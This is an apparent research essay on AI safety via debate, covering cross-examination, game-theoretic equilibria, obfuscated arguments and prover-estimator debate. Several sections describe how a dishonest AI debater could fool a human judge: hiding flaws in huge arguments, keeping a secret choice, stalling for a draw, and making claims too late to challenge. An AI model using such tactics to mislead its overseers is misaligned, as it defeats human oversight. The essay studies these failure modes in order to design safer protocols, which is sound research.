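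The Reds' best reply is therefore always a single fixed move, and the same holds for the Blues, so in an equilibrium both teams would have to play fixed moves. But if the Blues always play rock, the Reds should always play paper, and the Blues should then switch to scissors. The cycle never ends, so the game has no equilibrium.

The Reds' payoff against Blues who choose completely at random shows why mixing doesn't help.

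| Reds' chances of rock, paper and scissors | Reds' average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.007 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.107 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 |

### The same cycle in the clause game

The clause game from the NEXP argument can cycle in the same way. An example is the unsatisfiable formula with two variables and four clauses, where each assignment violates exactly one clause. Suppose the "no" debater names a clause and asks ten copies of the "yes" debater about each variable. The "yes" debater loses if any copies contradict each other. If each copy answers "true" for a variable with probability a, all ten agree on it with probability a¹⁰ + (1 − a)¹⁰, which is highest when a is 0 or 1. A calculation like the one for the Reds shows that the "yes" debater's best reply is always a fixed assignment. The "no" debater should then name the clause that this assignment violates,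 and the "yes" debater should switch to another assignment.

The NEXP argument avoids this cycle by assuming that the honest debater can predict its opponent's answers, which in effect lets it adapt last. But if each debater knows what the other knows, the dishonest debater's copies can also try to predict which clause the honest one will name. In training, both debaters adapt, and the trainer can't let the honest one adapt last without knowing which debater is honest.

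The cycle arises when the debater being questioned is defending a false claim. An honest debater with a satisfying assignment wins whichever clause its opponent names, so it has no reason to be unpredictable.

### Players who forget, and their equilibria

Game theorists had already studied similar games, in which a single forgetful player takes the place of the separate copies. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a penalty shoot-out with such a player. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. The game has no equilibrium, because in an equilibrium neither player could favour a side, yet a shooter who picks at random both times often makes two different choices and would do better by always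 choosing the same side.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when two numbers are equal: the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself, and the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. In team rock-paper-scissors, the two numbers differ widely. If the Blues know the Reds' probabilities, the Reds lose by 0.66 on average even with a best strategy, such as playing rock 41% of the time and paper 59%. If the Reds know the Blues' probabilities, they can win by at least 0.66. Whatever the teams do, at least one of them could therefore gain 0.66 or more by switching strategies, so the game has no equilibrium or anything close to one.

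Some games with forgetful players have equilibria, but it is difficult to determine which ones. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) reports that even finding the best reply to a known opponent is NP-hard in general. It gives an exact condition for an equilibrium to exist, but only for a subclass of these games in which best replies are easy to find.

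A weaker kind of equilibrium always exists, in which the player can't gain by changing one decision while all its others stay the same. Game theorists call this a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory. Team rock-paper-scissors has one when all four players choose completely at random, because a player who changes alone still matches its team-mate a third of the time.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient-based methods, which improve a strategy through many small adjustments, can search for such points. A point qualifies if no small change gives an improvement proportional to its size. Both the top of a hill and the bottom of a valley qualify, and for the Reds, random play is the bottom of a valley. Copies of a model share weights, so an update that makes one copy favour rock makes its team-mate favour rock too. As the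 table shows, the Reds' payoff then starts to rise, and further updates would push them towards always playing rock.

The weaker equilibrium can also be hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study games between two teams whose members choose independently, and look for strategies that no single player would want to change alone. With two players on each team, finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-complete, which means that a solution always exists but nobody knows an efficient general way to find it. With one player on each side, linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. They think their result explains why some natural learning algorithms failed to converge in earlier studies of two-against-two games. But the result concerns the hardest games of this kind, and a particular debate game could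 be much easier.

### A secret shared by the copies

Team-mates can avoid the conflict between matching and being unpredictable if they share a random signal that their opponents can't see. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, gives an example in which two team-mates and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team scores 1 if all three match. If the team-mates choose independently, the most they can guarantee is an average of 1/4, by each choosing at random. The opponent can't hold them below 1/2, because even if the opponent chooses at random, they can both always choose heads. With a shared signal, they can both choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half. This guarantees them 1/2, so the gap between 1/4 and 1/2 disappears.

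The same remedy works in team rock-paper-scissors. If each team secretly rolls its own die and both members play the move it selects, the average payoff is 0 and neither team can do better. In the penalty shoot-out, Tewolde and colleagues note that a coordinating signal lets the shooter kick left half the time and right the other half without the choices clashing. They exclude such signals from their analysis because a signal would act as a kind of memory.

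In debate, a developer could store a secret random number in each debater's saved state. All copies of a debater could use that number to choose the same answers, which the opponent couldn't predict. None of these researchers discuss this remedy for debate. It would give the clause game an equilibrium, but it would also give the dishonest debater the kind of secret assignment that makes the NEXP argument fail. The honest debater would have to guess which clause is false under that assignment, and with a large formula it might almost never win.

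Showing the number to both debaters would make the copies' answers predictable again, but it would also bring back the cycle, because the debaters would then be playing the original game.

A secret number does less damage when an argument has only a few unclear points, because the honest debater can ask about all of them before choosing what to attack. It does the most damage when there are too many to ask about, which is also when cross-examination improves most on ordinary questions.

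### Rewarding partial honesty

Even if honest play is stable, training may not reach it, because a judge who assumes that one debater is perfectly honest may not reward a model for lying less. Suppose two debaters tell ten lies each, and the judge catches both lying and picks a winner at random. If one debater cuts its lies to five but is still caught, its chance of winning is still only half.

A reader of the writeup suggested ending the debate with the first lie that either side exposes, which changes the result. If one debater tells five lies and the other tells ten, and each lie is equally likely to be exposed first, the debater who tells five wins two thirds of the time. Each further lie it drops improves its chances.

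abramdemski (2020) raised the same problem in *How should AI debate be judged?*, questioning whether debaters have enough incentive to justify their claims. Christiano replied that if nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time remaining, but he acknowledged that this assumption is false early in training. A debater may get away with a dishonest justification at first, but its opponent should eventually learn to challenge it, and then only honest justifications will hold up. On this account, the pressure to be honest increases only as fast as the opponent gets better at finding flaws.

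Christiano also wanted a penalty for untenable claims, on top of whatever a debater wins or loses on the disputed point. This could give a debater a reason to drop one bad claim even while it keeps others.

Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, proposed that the judge assign each answer a probability of being correct, and that each debater receive its own answer's probability minus its opponent's. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the better-rated debater gains 0.2 and the other loses 0.2. A small improvement then earns a small reward, although the improvement may only make the answer more plausible to the judge without making the debater more honest. Kosoy also suggested training the model on human debates first, so that it doesn't have to learn everything from wins and losses.

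The assumption that one debater is honest can also fail because of how the debaters choose their answers. If one model plays both sides, it may choose the same answer for each. abramdemski warned that pushing the debaters to give different answers could move both away from the best answer, so both end up lying. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested discarding identical answers and sampling again. Kosoy preferred to assign "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other, which guarantees that one of them has the correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

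### Playing for a draw

A debater that expects to lose has a reason to stall, since a draw is better for it than a loss. Barnes and colleagues planned to look for dishonest strategies that force a draw and then change the rules to block them, but this works only against the strategies that testers find.

Their rules also encouraged weak objections. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better chance of success. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning might concede an objection that it would defeat 80% of the time, because fighting it is riskier than conceding. But the judge had instructions to treat a conceded objection as probably valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong, but the correct inference depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what the judge infers.

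*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes replacing the zero-sum reward with a score that accumulates during the debate, so that a debater scores higher by conceding honestly than by continuing a dishonest argument. One objection was that in a zero-sum game, a dishonest debater's persistence doesn't matter at equilibrium unless it leads to a win. But if the debate can end in a draw, persisting can benefit the debater even without a win. Dropping the zero-sum rule, however, may give the debaters a reason to cooperate against the judge.

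Debaters who know how long a debate will last can also save an indefensible claim for the final step, when nobody can challenge it, as abramdemski pointed out. Christiano replied that with no time left, the judge should accept only what is self-evident and otherwise remain unsure. This stops a late claim from winning automatically, but a debater that was losing may still benefit from the judge's uncertainty.

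Some questions have no clear answer even if both debaters are honest. A reader of the writeup gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which depends on a vague definition. The judge could declare a tie, but the reader thought many debates might then end in uninformative ties. A tie also wouldn't help a person who asks which of two actions is right, because they still have to choose one even if "right" is vague.

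## Arguments too large for either debater to check

Questioning a past copy can reveal what a debater meant or knew when the copy was made, which is enough to expose a debater that keeps changing its meaning. But a false argument can be clear and still so large that even the debater who made it doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues described this as their next problem when they published cross-examination. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw, so a dishonest debater could win by making up a very large, slightly flawed argument.

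### An error spread over smaller and smaller intervals

In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater won because it could count the primes in each half of the range. Suppose the question is instead how many numbers from 2 to N divide a huge number X. The correct count is k, but the dishonest debater claims it is zero, and supports this by splitting the range in two and claiming zero for each half. The addition is right, so the claim about at least one half must be false. Each further split spreads the k divisors over more, smaller intervals. Once there are more than k intervals, some of the claims must be true, and the honest debater loses if the debate ends on one of those.

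Suppose the honest debater can search an interval of m numbers by itself. The range contains N/m intervals of that size, and at most k of them contain a divisor. If the debater has no information about where the divisors are, its chance of ending on a faulty interval is at most km/N, so it will almost certainly miss the error when km is much smaller than N.

This can happen even when both debaters know that the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, is the product of two primes, so it has only one divisor between 2 and its square root. Here k is 1 and N is about 2¹⁰²⁴. A debater that can search a trillion numbers (about 2⁴⁰) and otherwise has to guess will find the faulty interval about once in 2⁹⁸⁴ debates.

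Cross-examination doesn't help here. If the honest debater asks a past copy which half contains the divisor, the copy can truthfully say that it doesn't know, or it can repeat that neither half does, and ten copies will say the same. The claims are already precise, so questions can't clarify them, and the copy knows nothing that would help locate the error. The NEXP theorem avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and can find the flaw itself.

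A copy might still admit that RSA-2048 fails a primality test, which contradicts its conclusion. But the dishonest debater can reply that the test must be wrong. The honest debater then has to prove that the test is right, and that proof may also have too many steps for the judge to check.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in December 2020, with RSA-2048 as their first illustration. They called such a false argument an obfuscated argument. A few flawed steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too large for anyone to find them by a simple search. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

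A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably has a flaw somewhere. The judge can rarely distinguish the two cases by checking a step, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct too.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think RSA-2048 would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring, so that a failure to find mistakes in the proof is stronger evidence. They were more worried about arguments that look like ordinary honest ones, and described how to make them. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the claim is true and supports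 its answer. It defends each of these two points in the same way, and so on.

A logical version shows how well this hides the error. Let F be a false conclusion and A a claim with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these statements is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater then supports each statement in the same way, using another uncertain claim, B for the first and C for the second, which gives four statements.

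| If A is | and | the only false statement is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| True | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

A debater who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true has a one in four chance of picking the false statement. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and after twenty there are about a million, but still only one is false.

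Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate well might sometimes require infeasible computation. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest human debater could often create this problem with arguments in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

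Correct arguments also turned out to be large and fragile. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even that may not be enough, because if a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps that are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

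They also considered detecting obfuscated arguments by checking whether an argument matches how the debater really reached its belief, but an honest expert's argument may not match either. A physicist may know the answer quickly from experience and intuition about how to approach such problems, but a layperson needs it spelled out in small steps. That explanation can be so unlike the expert's own thinking that even the expert can't find a mistake in it.

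### What this meant for debate

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". They had hoped that a model's compact understanding of a problem would let it navigate an exponentially large argument, even with limited computing power. They now thought that people can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has the resources to verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in the complexity class MA. This class resembles NP, except that the program checking the short proof can toss coins and must be right at least two thirds of the time, not always.

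Debate can then verify two kinds of argument. Some are small enough that checking branches at random would find a flaw. Others are robust, meaning that they fail only if they contain many flaws, in which case a random search would find one. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without proving each case in a debate.

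They listed cross-examination as a solution to an earlier problem, ambiguity. The new problem doesn't undermine that use, but it does mean that an honest debater can get a clear answer about every phrase in an argument and still not know which step to attack.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this was the obvious next step, but thought the reasons for suspicion might be hard to justify. For example, a physicist may feel, from having solved many similar problems, that an approach will make a problem messy. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote each other's passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which limits it to problems in the complexity class MA.

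### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras started from this more modest goal. Their doubly-efficient debate, published in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, requires both the judge and the honest debater to work efficiently. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power.

Their main theorem on cross-examination concerns a program that can consult a person, with the person modelled as an oracle. Suppose the program decides a problem in T steps, and each question it puts to the person is l symbols long. Then, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, there is a debate protocol with cross-examination that always gives the right answer, and in which:

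- the honest debater runs in time O(T log T);
- the judge runs in time O(l log T);
- the judge asks the person O(1) questions.

The O means "up to a constant factor", so O(1) is a fixed number of questions however long the program runs. For a program with a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater's work is not much greater than running the program once.

The protocol is the game described earlier, in which one debater writes out the computation and the other points to a wrong step. The theorem is about debate with cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as letting the debaters and the judge question independent copies and also letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript. This protocol uses only the selective reading, so nobody questions a copy.

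Without cross-examination, the debate uses the familiar method of halving the computation. The honest debater still needs only O(T log T) time and the judge still asks a fixed number of questions. But the judge has to read complete memory states, which raises the judge's time to O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory the program uses.

Neither version involves asking a past copy what it meant. In the version for uncertain human judgements, copies answer questions only to supply the random numbers described earlier. This use of copies is optional, because the team's computer-checked proof in Lean takes its random numbers from an outside source.

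The version for uncertain judgements also needs the program to be robust. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the program outputs "yes" must change by less than Kδ, for some constant K. An average over many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a program that checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not. When the condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time and the judge asks O(K²) questions, which saves work only if K is smaller than about the square root of T.

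The honest debater avoids obfuscation because the entire argument is written out and is short enough to check. The debater runs the program, compares each step and finds the mistake. But this requires the debaters to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an intermediate kind of debate could handle longer arguments while keeping the honest debater's work feasible.

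### A second oracle for the debaters' shortcuts

A model may solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to check the solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, published in June 2024, represents this with two oracles, one that gives human judgements and one that gives answers the debaters know from experience. The debaters' oracle can answer everything the human one can and more, and either can answer "I don't know". A program can break each of the debaters' answers into a longer series of steps that a person can judge.

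Suppose a solution takes a million steps, each of which uses one of the debaters' shortcuts, and each shortcut expands into a million steps that a human can judge. Writing it all out would take a trillion steps. In a two-level debate, one debater writes the first million steps, its opponent picks one, and the debater expands only that one, for a total of two million steps.

Debate avoids expanding every step only if the opponent knows which one to pick. A dishonest debater can fill its argument with definite answers to questions where the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know". If one of those answers is wrong, neither debater can tell which, so the honest one has to expand all million steps.

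The post proposes that the honest debater use a fresh copy of the opponent to test whether it can solve the kind of problem it claims to have solved, rather than to ask what the opponent meant. In the factoring case, the honest debater multiplies two primes of its own and asks a copy that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some interval. The honest debater chose the primes, so it knows the answer and can catch a copy that bluffs. The post calls such a question a trapdoor.

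This requires the honest debater to produce trapdoor questions that the copy can't tell apart from real ones, which isn't always possible. In some puzzles, for example, the solver must find a number that, combined with a given text, makes a scrambling function called a cryptographic hash produce a prescribed output. Creating such a puzzle together with its solution can be as hard as solving one. It becomes easy if the setter can choose the output, because they can pick the solution first and calculate the output from it.

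A reader raised the more basic objection that the copy can answer "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, the honest debater then has to pick a step from the original argument, which it couldn't do. To count that answer against the opponent, the judge would need proof that the test question was about as hard as the disputed ones. According to the reply, nobody knew how to formalise this kind of similarity usefully, and a different protocol with better properties was still to come.

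### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The July 2026 version works as follows.

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is "yes". The prover receives a small starting reward, which tends to be larger when the estimator agrees with it.
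2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims, q.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules draw one combination at random using those probabilities and work out what it implies for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's previous probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
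5. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The game is zero-sum, and the rewards grow from round to round.

Suppose the prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. These estimates give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and correctly give the conclusion no chance of being true.

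The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is, so it gains nothing from an argument that confuses both debaters.

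### Stability and the guarantee

An honest prover needs a stable argument to win. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. An adversary needs to overturn two of the eight to break the majority. If it picks the two at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 necessary steps is less stable. If an adversary breaks one step at random, each step has only a one in twelve chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 12.

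If the argument were unstable, a dishonest estimator could hide a large error about the conclusion in tiny errors about the subclaims, and the prover would gain too little by exposing any one of them. Stability limits how quickly errors can shrink in this way. Rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, which makes up for what the prover loses before it catches the estimator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for the prover and one for the estimator. Let d be the number of levels of splitting. An honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim earns on average at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. If a prover answers only a fraction p of questions correctly, some estimator can limit its average earnings to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small allowance η. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may cause a correct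 answer to lose but shouldn't reward lying.

If almost all questions have suitable arguments, the prover therefore answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time at equilibrium, where ε sets how close to optimal the play has to be. At this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. This order also avoids the cycle that can arise in cross-examination, where each debater keeps adapting to the other. An honest prover wins against any estimator, so going first doesn't hurt it, while a dishonest one faces an opponent that can adapt. So the trainer can always let the estimator adapt last without knowing who is honest. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

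Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With 12 subclaims per round and five rounds, an opponent that chose branches at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 12⁵, or 248,832, debates. With prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal scales as ρ⁵, which is 1,024 if ρ is 4. There is no such reduction for the 12-step proof, because ρ equals q.

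The estimator's computation, measured in calls to the prover, includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten, so q has to stay small. The proof shows that a small estimator exists, but training still has to find it. The proof's own construction is impractical because it repeatedly corrects the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain.

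The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, and the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

### Barnes's objection

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change in the next version, but the 2026 version keeps it.

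Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked why. Pfau thought the result should matter to most people who knew about the problem, unless Barnes had already seen the problem as purely one of completeness, meaning whether correct answers can win. Barnes replied that the 2020 account had posed it that way. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples.

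Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. The honest debaters in the early experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought it plausible that the 2020 recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The second reason was that a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. They would know this for a proof that a primality test works, but not for a claim that a number has no factors.

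Irving agreed and wanted experiments designed to look for obfuscation, since most earlier ones had been too weak to detect it. When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Barnes was discussing the earlier definition of stability, but the 12-step proof also does poorly under the corrected one.

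Like cross-examination, the protocol also assumes that the two debaters have similar abilities. A much stronger prover could make arguments that only it knew how to navigate. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving answered that similar abilities are required and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or context.

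I think Barnes is right that the protocol moves the difficulty instead of removing it.

 Its guarantee discourages lying even when an argument is obfuscated, but a correct answer that has only unstable arguments still loses.

### What prover-estimator debate gives up

The estimator doesn't argue, so it can't explain why a subclaim is wrong, offer a better argument or choose where the debate goes next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments found in the 2018 game. Without counterarguments, the estimator also can't question a past copy of the prover and quote its answer.

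The protocol retains one element of cross-examination. In the last round, the prover answers questions without seeing any of the debate, so, as in the NEXP argument, it can't adjust its answers to suit the branch under dispute. But this questioning is automatic and happens only at the end, and the estimator can't choose the questions.

The theorem doesn't need more than this because it assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer, which claims in ordinary language often lack. Suppose the prover in the iceberg debate offers the subclaim "the iceberg's displacement increases", and the estimator gives it a 50% chance. The prover can say this is too low and defend the reading that covers only the ice, under which the subclaim is true. If the estimator had said 90%, the prover could have called that too high and chosen the reading that includes the air, under which the subclaim is false.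 Cross-examination was designed to stop the prover from choosing the meaning after seeing the probability, which can make almost any estimate look wrong.

### The open problem

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how developers might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It lists four ingredients for a training process that rewards the right behaviour: debate, guarantees that the model explores enough possible answers, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Continued training during use would then have to keep the model's behaviour in line with those rewards. The sketch covers only settings where single mistakes aren't disastrous.

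The open problems in AISI's research agenda on computational complexity include designing a protocol that brings back counterarguments and, as an extension, cross-examination, while still avoiding obfuscated arguments. They also include reducing the estimator's computation and finding a better definition of stability.

The main difficulty is that a counterargument has to target something specific, while prover-estimator debate works because the estimator doesn't have to locate the flaw. If the rules favour the prover when the estimator has no specific objection, a prover can again win with an obfuscated argument, but if the estimator can win just by claiming there must be a flaw somewhere, a prover with a long, honest argument will lose.

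Choosing questions for cross-examination poses the same difficulty. Past copies add the most power when they commit a debater to something too long to write down, but an opponent with limited computing power is then least likely to know what to ask. The NEXP theorem and the protection against obfuscation therefore depend on opposite assumptions about the honest debater's resources.

The existing proof is also hard to extend to questions of 200 characters. It shows that the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, which makes sense when each subclaim is either true or false and there are only 2ᑫ combinations. There are far more possible questions, and there is no list of correct ones to compare them with.

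AISI's agenda includes the question of whether methods from proofs with several provers could help. The standard methods rely on finite fields, so they don't work with human judgements. A more limited combination of cross-examination and prover-estimator debate may be easier, in which the estimator questions a past copy only about what a subclaim means and still expresses any doubt about its truth as a probability. The estimator would then need to recognise an ambiguous phrase, which is often possible without knowing where the argument fails. Nobody has yet proved that such a protocol keeps the guarantees of prover-estimator debate.

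## Why debate training has not used cross-examination

When the debaters are language models, a developer can make a past copy just by cutting a debater's context (the text it receives before each reply) back to the point in question. Even so, researchers who train debaters have so far not used cross-examination.

### What a developer would have to decide

Barnes and colleagues mention three games that could approximate cross-examination, but they give rules only for the two that people play. A developer would have to write the rules for the third, which is for machine-learning systems, starting with what a past copy should remember.

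Many current models write private reasoning before their visible reply. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, neither the judge nor the opponent could read a debater's reasoning. A past copy that keeps its reasoning can use it to answer questions about what it meant, but that reasoning can also contain the kind of secret choice that defeats the NEXP argument. If the developer deletes the reasoning, the copy must infer what it meant from a short public statement, so an honest debater may contradict itself by accident.

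In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let both debaters read the critic's reasons for its position. Sharing a past copy's reasoning the same way would fit Barnes and colleagues' assumption that each debater knows what the other knows. But a debater that loses whenever its reasoning reveals a plan may learn to keep plans out of its reasoning.

Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random choice, so ten copies asked the same question can give ten different answers. This helps to catch a debater that hasn't settled on a meaning, but it can also hurt an honest debater by chance. If an honest copy gives a misleading answer 2% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten copies will do so, and the questioner can quote that one. If the rate is 5%, the chance rises to 40%. A developer could make the model always choose the likeliest word,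 so that every copy answers the same question identically, but a small change in wording might still change the answer. Alternatively, the judge could see a count of all ten answers, though this would take longer to read.

The cost depends mainly on whether copies reason before they answer. A training experiment from July 2026, described below, allows a rough estimate. Each of its longer debates had six pieces of text of up to 768 tokens (word fragments), or about 4,500 tokens in all, and a training step of 512 debates cost about $2.50. If one debater in each debate questioned ten copies, each copy would read about 1,750 tokens before writing a 768-token answer, for a total of 7,680 tokens written. At the same prices, a step would cost nearly twice as much, even without training on the copies' answers. If the copies answered in 50 tokens without reasoning, most of the extra cost would come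 from rereading earlier text, which software can store and reuse.

Deciding how to reward a copy's answers is harder. In debate training, the reward for a debater's statements normally depends on the verdict. But the questioner quotes only one of ten answers, so the judge never sees the other nine. If only quoted answers earn rewards, a debater can protect itself by giving answers too vague to be worth quoting, and training may encourage the evasiveness that cross-examination is supposed to expose. If all ten answers earn the same reward, nine get credit or blame for a verdict they didn't affect.

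Kenton and colleagues designed their training method for ordinary debate, but it could help here. The trainer picks one turn at random, runs the debate once up to that point, and samples several independent replies. The debate then continues separately from each reply to its own verdict, so the trainer can compare the replies. A developer could handle a past copy's answer in the same way, by sampling several answers, inserting each into an otherwise identical debate, and rewarding it according to the result. The method already makes copies of a debater from a saved point, but each copy only continues its own debate, and no debater quotes its words in another branch.

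### Related methods

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used a form of cross-examination to detect factual errors. One model makes a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera." A second model, the examiner, asks it related questions, then follow-up questions, for at most five turns. In this example, the first model answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, which contradicts its claim, so the examiner rejects the claim.

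Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA on questions from four datasets. The examiner detected over 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 18% to 36% of its false claims, depending on the dataset. Related questions can therefore reveal errors that a direct challenge misses.

Unlike in debate cross-examination, the questioned model in this method has access to all the earlier questions and its own answers, so it could keep a false story consistent. These models had no incentive to do so, because nobody had trained them to get claims past an examiner. The method also has no opposing debater, and the examiner decides whether the claim is true.

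Other researchers have let the judge take part. A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes a research agenda, developed with New York University, in which two debaters and a judge hold a single unstructured conversation. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* calls this "human-moderated AI-AI debate". The judge can ask what a phrase means, but the debater who answers has read the whole debate and can still choose whichever meaning is convenient.

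Anthropic's experiments were simpler than the agenda. In earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The debaters argued about a passage that the judge couldn't read. After 50 steps of training the debaters and the judge, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Each debater committed to its argument before hearing any objections and had no later round in which to change what the argument meant.

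*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) does describe a form of debate in which a debater can question a past copy of its opponent and use transparency tools to examine the copy's internal computation. The debater could win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking. If the tools worked well enough, they might also reveal a secret choice that the copy wouldn't admit to.

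Hubinger saw several obstacles to training such a system. The debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, that doing so wins debates, and what bad behaviour looks like. To recognise deception, they would seem to need examples of deceptive models, which the training is meant to avoid producing. The debater assigned the weaker answer also has to make arguments it doesn't believe, so the rules must allow this but forbid more dangerous deception. Hubinger considered the NEXP theorem a strong theoretical argument for the design, but thought the practical advantage might be very small because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

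### What happened when researchers trained debaters

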